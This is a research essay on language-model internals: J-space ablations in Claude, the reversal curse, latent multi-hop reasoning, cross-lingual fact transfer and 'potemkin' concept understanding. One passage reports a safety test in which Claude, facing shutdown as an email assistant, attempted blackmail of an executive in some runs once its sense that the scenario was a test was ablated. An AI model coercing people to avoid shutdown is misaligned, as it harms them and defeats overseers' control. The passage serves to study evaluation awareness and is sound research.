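Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in the text and removed the activation's component along each of them. They called the ablation light, medium or heavy according to the range of layers it covered. They spared any word that was among Claude's ten most likely next words in a normal run, to disrupt Claude's silent reasoning without just preventing it from saying the answer.

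Claude normally scored close to 100 percent on two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Heavy ablation reduced this to almost zero, but it changed Claude's predictions on ordinary text only slightly at most positions.

The predictions that did change tended to depend on something Claude had inferred from the context, such as the subject of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, Claude still continued these passages fluently, but with a generic word instead of one specific to the context.

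The researchers then ran fourteen tests:

| Effect of the ablation | Tests |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; extracting an answer from a passage; classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Score well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Two-step questions; analogies; decoding a simple cipher; translation; summaries; trivia questions; sonnets |
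| Much smaller with written steps than without | School mathematics problems, which Claude either worked through in writing or answered directly (two tests) |

Sonnet writing suffered, as two-step questions did. A sonnet has to keep to its subject for fourteen lines and reach its rhymes sensibly, so a poor one can still be good English. Translation also suffered, even though Claude could continue a Spanish passage with the wrong language in its J-space. Writing plausible Spanish is easier than writing the particular Spanish that an English sentence requires.

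Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference between the two mathematics tests by where Claude keeps its intermediate results. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, Claude has to work out 21 and then 42 without writing either of them. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can read the 21 back from the text when it needs to double it, and doesn't have to hold the number in the J-space.

This explanation is reasonable, but the design of the ablation may also have contributed to the result. The researchers would not have removed the direction for "21" at the position where Claude is about to write it, because the number is among its most likely next words there. They would have removed it when Claude answers directly, because 21 is then an unspoken step. Writing out the steps therefore protects the intermediate results from the ablation and also makes them available to read.

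Removing directions for a single subject can also change what Claude decides to do. In one safety test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Normally, Claude's reasoning described the situation as a test 71 percent of the time, and Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", Claude mentioned a test 3 percent of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In the published example, its reasoning is still fluent, but it treats the shutdown as real.

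### How selective is the damage?

An ablation can damage more than its target. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed ten directions in the first third of the middle layers. Claude still wrote coherently, but in a more detached and mechanical style. When they removed more directions or chose later layers, the responses tended to become less coherent, and Haiku 4.5 lost coherence before its style changed. *J-Space* concludes that the selectivity is substantial but "not really absolute". The experiments therefore do not show that Claude could write fluently without any J-space.

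General damage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, however. In the stream-of-consciousness experiment, disturbing the activations by the same amount in other ways left Claude's style almost unchanged. This is a better control than deleting ten random directions, which would remove much less of an activation than deleting the ten strongest.

The fourteen tests differ in the kind of answer they require as well as in their need for silent reasoning. Most of the tests on which performance held up require a choice or words copied from a passage, while small errors can accumulate over a summary or sonnet. But length alone can't explain the results, because performance held up fairly well on mathematics with written steps, which also takes many words, and not on analogies, which take only a few.

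The format of the answer may matter more. Multiple-choice exams and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but only the multiple-choice scores held up when the J-space was removed. Claude may need the J-space to produce a fact, but not to recognise it among four options. Elhelo and colleagues found a similar difference during training, where facts that a model could at first only recognise often did not carry over to other formats.

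Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks "automatic", by analogy with things people do without concentrating. They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks survive the ablation would then be true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether any given task will need the J-space.

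A more informative proposal is that Claude needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context requires. One experiment comes close to testing this while keeping the concept the same. Claude read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either that country or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the direction for the implied concept in the early part of the middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name it. But when Claude had to name something else, the same removal made it about five times as likely to name the implied concept by mistake. Suppressing another concept of the same kind by an equal amount had a much smaller effect.

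Human intuitions about which tasks need thought are evidently a poor guide here. Naming a country from clues seems to require inference, yet it did not depend on the early representation. The criterion does fit avoiding France, which requires Claude to identify the country and then do something unusual with the result.

A single calculation can also take place partly inside the J-space and partly outside it. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the directions for 4 or 17 in the J-space had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside it. The result, 21, appeared in the J-space. The next step used a direction for "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70.

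Content outside the J-space can still affect what a model writes. In online comments on the study, Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, describes testing this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. He split the representations of concepts such as "elephant" into a J-space part and a remainder, then added each to the model's activations separately. The remainder made the concept's word about a billion times more probable, yet the model never named the concept and denied noticing anything. He also found that the model's ability to report a concept rose smoothly as he counted more directions as part of the J-space, which suggests that the boundary is gradual.

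### Ignoring a message, passing it on or using it

Even a perfectly selective ablation would not show what the rest of the network does with a representation. He and Wu illustrate this with a network of two components. The source stores who is holding which object, and the receiver stores where people are. The network can correctly give the football's location, but it fails when the researchers cut the connection between them.

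The source may have sent the name of the person with the football, which the receiver then looked up in its own memory. This is what He and Wu call *recombination*. Or the source may have found the location itself and sent it to the receiver, which only repeated it. They call this *relay*. In recombination, unlike relay, the receiver combines the information with something it knows, but cutting the connection has the same effect in both cases.

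To tell them apart, He and Wu take the source's message from one input and insert it while the network is working on another. In the original input, Bill is in the hospital, and Jeff is holding the football in the room. The inserted message comes from an input in which Bill is holding the football in the kitchen. Each possibility now predicts a different answer:

| What the receiver does with the inserted message | Answer |
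|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Repeats the answer from the other input | Kitchen |
| Takes Bill's name from it and looks him up in its own memory | Hospital |

The hospital is the wrong answer to both original inputs. The network can reach it only by combining Bill's name from one input with his location from the other.

He and Wu built a small language model for this test, with 6.9 million parameters and four components that can communicate only through a shared workspace. The four versions they trained correctly answered 98 percent of new questions that needed facts from two components. Turning off the workspace lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one component could answer alone. When the researchers inserted a message from another input, the models gave the answer that combined this message with the original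 input in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without the insertion.

The message changed the output by changing what the receiver looked up. Restoring the receiver's original memory searches while leaving the inserted message in place brought back the original output in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. Giving the receiver the altered searches without the message reproduced the message's effect, also in 2,047 cases.

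But a workspace does not guarantee that its contents will be used this way. He and Wu trained two further models that differed only in their training data. For one, they scrambled the receiver's own records during training, so only the source could work out the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 new questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary patching test could not distinguish them either, because repeating and recombining would lead to the same answer. The football test distinguished them, since the model trained on scrambled records repeated the other input's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other model recombined in all 512.

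A third design had a workspace but hardly used it. One component could read all the records and answered the questions by itself. It still got 2,017 of 2,048 answers right when it received nothing from the workspace.

A model may use a workspace even if it still performs well after the workspace is ablated. Two models with a second route between their components lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512 when the workspace was turned off. Yet inserting a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of a similar size. These models were therefore using the workspace, although they performed almost as well without it. Claude may likewise use its J-space to classify sentiment or judge grammar, even though its scores hardly fall when the researchers remove the strongest directions.

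Conversely, a low score on sonnets or summaries after an ablation may exaggerate how much those tasks need the J-space, because an ablation can do more harm than the missing information explains. With the workspace off, He and Wu's four main models correctly answered 21 to 27 percent of the two-fact questions, although the receiver's own memory contained enough information to get about half of them right.

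Some of the swaps in Claude pass a version of the football test, including the one from "spider" to "ant" and the one that led Claude to name Victor Hugo. In the calculation, replacing 21 with 63 favoured the answer 133, and replacing 42 with 63 favoured 70. The answers differed because Claude still had to double the number and add 7 in the first case, but only had to add 7 in the second. The ablations offer no such evidence about sonnets, translations or summaries, because they remove content without replacing it with anything that would predict a particular new answer.

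In a variant of their model, He and Wu also tested whether one message could serve several receivers. A single source fed three components that stored people's locations, colours and access rights. When they inserted one message, all three components gave their own recombined answers in 84 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent without it. This is close to a direct test of broadcast, but it was possible because they built every connection themselves. In Claude, the J-space shares the residual stream with everything else, so information may still travel by other routes.

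Their test of an ordinary language model covered one narrow use, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote a name and then had to look it up in a table of codes. Inserting the representation of a different name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

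## Facts that a model can reach from one direction or language only

A widely readable representation of Japan helps a model answer a question about Lena Hart only if the question activates that representation. Whether this happens can depend on which part of the fact the question starts from and the language it is asked in.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. Thirty facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model saw each fact in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. It also saw a third set of facts in both orders, which could have taught it that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked questions in new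 wordings:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more striking because, given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the set. This held in all 12 training runs, with models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. A run with more than ten times as many documents did no better.

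When the researchers put "A is B" in the prompt instead of the training data, the same family of models inferred "B is A" almost every time. GPT-3 could therefore make this inference, but training on "A is B" had not given it a record it could apply the inference to.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When asked about the parents it had named, it could name their child 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because outsiders do not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

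People also have trouble recalling facts in reverse. Jack, for example, knows that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H but cannot say who lives in 23-H when asked. Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as GPT-3 did, though they mention that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards.

### Why the path runs one way

When a model learns to predict the next token, training on a text of tokens x₁ to x_L raises

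p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

Training on the sentence "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" makes "Japan" more probable after "Lena Hart". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the sentence does not directly reinforce the reverse prediction, "Lena Hart" after "Japan". Training makes each adjustment only to improve the current prediction, not to prepare the representation of Japan for the reverse question.

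A very simple model of memory makes the asymmetry plain. Berglund and colleagues cite research that describes a transformer's MLPs as stores of one-way pairs, each linking a clue to an answer. Let *a* be the activation for the clue and *b* the activation for the answer, both of length 1. If a new question produces the activation *x*, the pair returns

(a · x) b,

which is the answer, scaled by how closely the new clue matches the old one. If *x* is *a*, the result is *b*. If *x* is *b*, the result is at most some more of *b*. No clue can make this pair return *a*. For that, the model needs a second pair with the roles exchanged.

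*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified transformer, far less complicated than real networks, is trained on forward facts alone, the block of weights that would have to hold the reverse facts is exactly zero. The model then scores the right answer to a reversed question no higher than a wrong one, as Berglund and colleagues had found in GPT-3.

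### Biographies memorised word for word

In this simple account, the clue is whatever the activation contained when the language model learned to predict the answer. The clue may include much of the surrounding text, and it need not be the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how much this matters. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Their success with questions depended on how much the biographies varied:

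| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings in the same fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The few successes in the first row came mainly from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. More repetition did not help. A model five times as large still could not answer the questions after training on the single biographies 1,350 times.

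Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out where in a biography each fact became readable. In a model trained on one version of each biography, a probe identified the employer with only about 2 percent accuracy until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. In a model trained on five shuffled rewordings of each biography, probes could identify all six facts nearly perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

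The first model had evidently learned something like "the person born on this date in this city, who studied this subject at this university, works for Meta". A question gives only the name, which doesn't match that description well. Shuffling and rewording the text changes everything around the employer except the name, so only the name consistently predicts the employer.

These probes could still have detected information that the models did not use. But in a second test Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models only a person's name, and the accuracy of the probes closely followed the accuracy of the answers across all versions of the training text. This makes it much more likely that the models needed the link to the name to answer the questions.

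Only some of the biographies need to be rewritten. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single shuffled biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. The models seem to have learned to attach facts to names from the people with five biographies, and then did so for everyone. Adding text from Wikipedia and books did not help, so the extra material has to resemble the facts it is meant to help with. Accuracy also reached 86.6 percent with one fixed biography per person when questions were mixed into the original training instead of saved for later.

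### One further operation

If a fact is available to a model, the model should at least be able to answer a direct question about it. In a companion part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could state nearly everyone's birth month and subject of study, and fine-tuned it on questions that required one more operation. Some questions asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Others asked the model to compare two people's subjects on an invented scale of "luckiness". The model either answered immediately or first wrote down the facts it needed.

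| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered month (10,000 people in training) | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Luckier subject (50,000 people in training) | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The model had only twelve months to sort into odd and even, so 10,000 examples should have been plenty. For the subjects, accuracy was barely better than guessing even with 2.5 million examples. Practising with written facts and then answering without them didn't help much either, and accuracy on the second question rose only to 55.0 percent.

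The operations are easy for a model. GPT-4, for example, could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum. Models had difficulty applying an operation to something they first had to recall. Some could give a person's full birth date but not the birth year alone. The year always came after the month and day in the training text, so the models needed the month and day to recall it.

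Allen-Zhu and Li tested reverse search by giving the models all six facts about a person and asking only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero, and it improved only when the training biographies stated some facts before the name. Similarly, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time and the previous one 0.8 percent of the time.

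To find the preceding Bible verse, GPT-4 wrote down the number of the given verse, subtracted one, and recited the verse with that number. This workaround succeeded because Bible texts on the web print numbers both before and after the verses, so the model had learned to get from a verse to its number as well as from the number to the verse. Novels have no such numbering, so the workaround isn't available for them.

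### Two steps without writing anything down

A two-step question needs one stored pair to supply the clue for another. If the first returns *b*, and the second links a clue *a₂* to an answer *c*, together they return

(a₂ · b) c.

A model can chain two facts this way only if the first is retrieved in a form that can trigger recall of the second, and the second is stored in a later layer than the first. Shi and Dai and colleagues disagree, in effect, about which condition newly learned facts fail to meet. The swap from "spider" to "ant" in Claude shows that facts learned in ordinary training can meet both.

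Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term *compositionality gap* for cases where a model knows two facts but fails to answer a question that combines them. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate answer correctly but then don't use it in the higher layers.

A model's correct answers are harder to interpret than its failures. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) warns that memorised answers to two-step questions can explain much, though not all, of what models get right. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might say "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together.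 Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test that makes such luck unlikely, described in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026). One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Hardly any text connects Nikola Tesla with radon, element 86. The models had to give the answer immediately:

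| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

This is a large improvement in under three years. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with such combinations, and proposed two questions to test the prediction by 2026. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80 percent of the time, while Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts.

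Greenblatt obtained the scores for Gemini and Opus 4 by following each question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46 percent on two-step questions and Opus 4 scored 17 percent. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt discouraged it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10 percent.

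Missing knowledge cannot explain the failures. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single steps correctly, and 96.8 percent of the combined questions when it could write out its reasoning. Without writing out its reasoning, every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared recalled facts with facts in the prompt. It used chains of real relations, such as "director of" and "year of birth", and tested each model only on chains whose every link it could recall. In October 2026, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of large open models, completed 37 to 64 percent of two-step chains from memory and at most 12 percent of chains with four steps or more. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names so that memory could not help, all three completed every two-step chain and at least 94 percent of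 three-step chains.

These models can evidently take two steps but lack a way to use remembered facts in them. Providing the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success either. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network as a list of connections between labels. The same three models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given label, but they named a label exactly two connections away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.

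Smaller models may not have learned to take the second step at all. In a later part of the biography series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each shared a birth year with one of three other people, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. After training on a trillion tokens, models with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 percent at best, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text separated the parts of the prompt.

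### The same fact in another language

A model can also know a fact in one language and fail to retrieve it in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that learned about certain people and things in English, then learned Persian from text that never mentioned those people or things. Its transfer score, which measures how many of the English facts it could retrieve in Persian, was 39.9 percent.

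Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much it is worth to read a fact in the other language. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic and mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted

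accuracy in English = α + β_E · N_E + β_A · N_A,

where N_E and N_A count the English and Arabic documents that stated the fact. The ratio β_A / β_E is the value of an Arabic document as a fraction of an English one. They calculated the same ratio for questions in Arabic and averaged the two.

The result was 0.9 percent for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9 percent for one with 7 billion. At 0.9 percent, a model would have to read a fact about 110 times in one language to gain as much as from one reading in the other. The straight-line formula is only an approximation, since a model learns more from the first few readings than from later ones. A smaller model trained on English and Russian did about as badly, at 1.9 percent.

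Arabic and English differ in grammar, script and much else, so Gaber and colleagues removed these differences by training models on English and a copy of English in which every token had a new number. Learning a fact in one copy did not help the model in the other, whether the model had 360 million or 7 billion parameters. The model had learned the language twice, and although the two sets of word representations had much the same structure, matching words did not have matching representations.

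They then tied part of each word's initial representation to that of its twin. With 20 percent tied, a reading in the other copy was 8.6 percent as effective as a direct one, and with 50 percent tied, it was 82.7 percent as effective. Starting the twins at the same values without tying them gave only 78.6 percent, because training gradually moved them apart.

In real languages, Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the value of a reading from 0.9 to 12.6 percent in the smaller model, and doing the same with Russian raised it from 1.9 to 23.3 percent. With a scrambled dictionary the figure for Arabic was only 3.0 percent, so the words had to match in meaning. Most of the gap still remained. The researchers suspect that one of the causes is words missing from the dictionary, which their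 method spells out letter by letter. These would probably include names like Cultramive.

These models are small by commercial standards. Other researchers have found that the gap narrows in larger models, and the rise from 0.9 to 5.9 percent is consistent with this. Researchers also disagree about what a wrong answer in the second language means. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) notes that most earlier work attributed the gap to a barrier that biases the answers, and distinguishes this from unbiased error, in which the answers scatter more widely. A model with scattered answers still has access to the fact, and asking it several times should help. Scatter cannot easily explain the result for copied English, where extra readings in one copy did not help with the other.

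### Clusters in the knowledge of GPT-4.1

Looking for silos in a finished commercial model is harder, because nobody outside the company knows what its training data contained in each language. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, studied GPTKB, a collection of more than 100 million statements generated by GPT-4.1. GPTKB's makers prompted the model for facts about one subject, then for facts about every new name in its answers, and repeated the process. This produced a network of about 6 million people, places and things.

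The prompts were in English, as was more than 90 percent of the content. Of the paths that led from an English entry to one in another language, only 22.6 percent returned to English. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, the figure was below 10 percent. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the model's knowledge in other languages forms separate, dense clusters.

However, the network records only what GPT-4.1 mentioned, not everything it could have said. An entry about a Japanese village is likely to lead to one about a neighbouring village, and once the names are in Japanese, the model may continue in Japanese. The clusters would look the same even if the model could state all those facts in English on request, so they are consistent with separate stores but don't test for them.

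### How a shared concept can leave a fact behind

These findings are consistent with the evidence that models use a common form for different languages in their middle layers. A fact is a link between two things, and a model can share both things across languages without sharing the link. Suppose a model uses the same direction for Japan in English and Arabic. It has learned in English that Lena Hart is a Japanese citizen, and now it reads a question about her in Arabic. The stored link can activate the direction for Japan, but it responds to the activation that her English name produces. If her name in Arabic script produces a different one, a · x is small and the model does not retrieve the fact.

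The problem hardly arises for France, because the model learns what kind of thing France is from huge amounts of text in each language, and the English and Arabic names can come to produce much the same activation. The model has far less text to learn from about a little-known novelist. This difference would explain why Lindsey and colleagues could move "small" and "hot" between languages in Haiku, while Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer for a bicycle company that nobody had heard of.

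One failed remedy supports this account. Gaber and colleagues trained a model to give matching English and Arabic passages similar average activations, but the value of a reading in the other language rose only to 2.5 percent. Two passages can have similar average activations even if the activations for the one name that matters are quite different.

### Second copies

The most direct remedy for one-way facts is to train the model on the other direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact, roughly "Japan of citizen a is Lena Hart". These models did far better on reversed questions. They argue that collecting more ordinary text would not be enough, because most things are mentioned so rarely that a fact about them may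 appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

Another remedy is to change the training task. GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama scored 0, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023).

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such training changes inside a model. They hid words in statements of the form "A is B" and trained models to restore them. In tests on invented celebrities, BERT, an older model, then answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0 percent. When the researchers never hid A, both scores fell to zero. As the one-way account predicts, the models had to be trained to produce A from B.

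The activations for a fact and its reverse were no closer together than those for unrelated facts, although they should have been if the training had created a single record for both directions. A simple classifier also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, but they measured only 20 facts and would have missed a more complicated connection. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites similar findings for languages, where models often store a fact twice even though their answers agree.

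When a model stores a fact as two copies instead of one shared record, correcting one copy can leave the other out of date. If Lena Hart gave up her Japanese citizenship, engineers might correct the entry that starts from her name but not the one that starts from Japan. The model would then give contradictory answers in fluent English.

Written reasoning and facts in the prompt avoid this problem, because the model can read the same text for any purpose. But written reasoning has to start from something the model can recall. If a model is asked which novelist has just become a citizen of Japan, it could list novelists and check each one's citizenship, but this fails if it never lists Lena Hart.

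Putting the information in the prompt does not remove every difference between languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on questions about a passage in the prompt, which was in English or one of 16 other languages. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.062 lower on average when the passage was not in English. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, and the largest drop, 0.101.

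## Concepts that models define correctly and then misapply

Like a fact, a concept may be available for some tasks and not for others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, the model correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a short poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered that it does not.

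GPT-4o could state the rule and could tell that the two words broke it, yet it wrote the line anyway.

### When an exam for people is valid for a model

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume the student can also recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this assumption works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a single question can expose it.

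To make this precise, let X be all the texts that bear on a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* f gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts S such that, for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

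A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the concept. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. The exam is valid for models too if F_l is the same as F_h, the corresponding set for people. But if models can misinterpret the concept in ways that people cannot, a model may pass the exam and still lack the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages with fake façades.

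The definition assumes that a model has one interpretation, which gives each text a single value. GPT-4o's behaviour with the cat poem does not fit this assumption, because it treated "soft" as a valid ending when it wrote the line but as invalid when it judged the rhyme. Elga and Rayo's access table describes this behaviour better because it has a separate row for each condition.

### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

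Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

In the classification task, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. Some of the examples came from poetry competitions, from doctoral students in economics and from Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled. In the generation task, it had to write an example under extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. These are the shares of wrong answers, with the figures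 for each subject averaged over the seven models:

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 27% | 21% | 35% | 28% |
| Generating | 40% | 71% | 16% | 40% |
| Editing | 34% | 42% | 29% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall failure rate of 0.55 for classification because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. They did not double the rates for the other two tasks, so the published figures make classification look hardest, although the models made the fewest mistakes on it. The undoubled error rates don't show which task is hardest either, because guessing would get half of the classification questions right and almost none of the others.

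The models did worst at generating examples in game theory, but this may have little to do with how well they understood the concepts. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. A model might have to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that a specified number of outcomes were Pareto-optimal, sometimes without repeating any number. It could understand the concept and still miscount. Each model also wrote at most nine such examples, so a few mistakes had a large effect on the result.

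The high error rate for classifying biases is doubtful for a different reason. The correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post, and it is debatable whether, for example, someone who distrusts a secretive girlfriend is showing "naive cynicism".

### Models that reject their own examples

A model might misapply a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it. To test whether models instead contradict themselves, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. Each model then classified what it had written in a separate query.

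They doubled these scores too. Without the doubling, the models gave inconsistent answers 11 percent of the time on average. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o and about 31 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On game theory, Claude's rate was 52 percent, slightly worse than chance. The other seven models stayed below 10 percent overall. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, gave inconsistent answers 2 percent of the time or less.

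Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. That may be true of GPT-4o, but contradictions cannot explain most of the other models' failures. DeepSeek-R1 got 52 percent of its edits wrong and almost never contradicted itself. The two tests are not closely matched, because a model that chooses its own examples can choose easy ones. Even so, a model can be consistently wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which applied concepts more consistently when writing and evaluating also reproduced more of the known clinical errors in a case study, even after allowing for their benchmark scores.

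Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needed no experts. After a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of the answers to which it had added a deliberate mistake. The grades differed from the expected ones 31 percent of the time. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong.

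Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because the test misses any mistake that a model makes and then approves. But the test also counts slips in calculation or grading, so the rate could still overstate how often a model lacks the concept.

### Missing concepts and careless mistakes

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and warns that a single success or failure does not prove whether a model has a capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of spelling. A model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens and have no direct access to its letters, so a spelling mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Haikus and rhymes depend on syllables and sounds, which a model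 trained on text can learn only indirectly.

This does not excuse the line about the cat, because GPT-4o, when asked, correctly answered that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme. But answering that question was much easier than writing the line, because the question supplied both words. To write the line, the model had to work out which lines should rhyme and then find a word with the right sound and a suitable meaning. "Soft" also sounds rather like "frost" and "lost". Ma and Rui found that two large open models took the sound for a couplet's rhyme from the last word of the previous line. A model that did the same here would try to match "frost" instead of "out". In that case, GPT-4o would have the concept of an ABAB scheme but would have written the line using a method suited to couplets. Nobody has tested this explanation.

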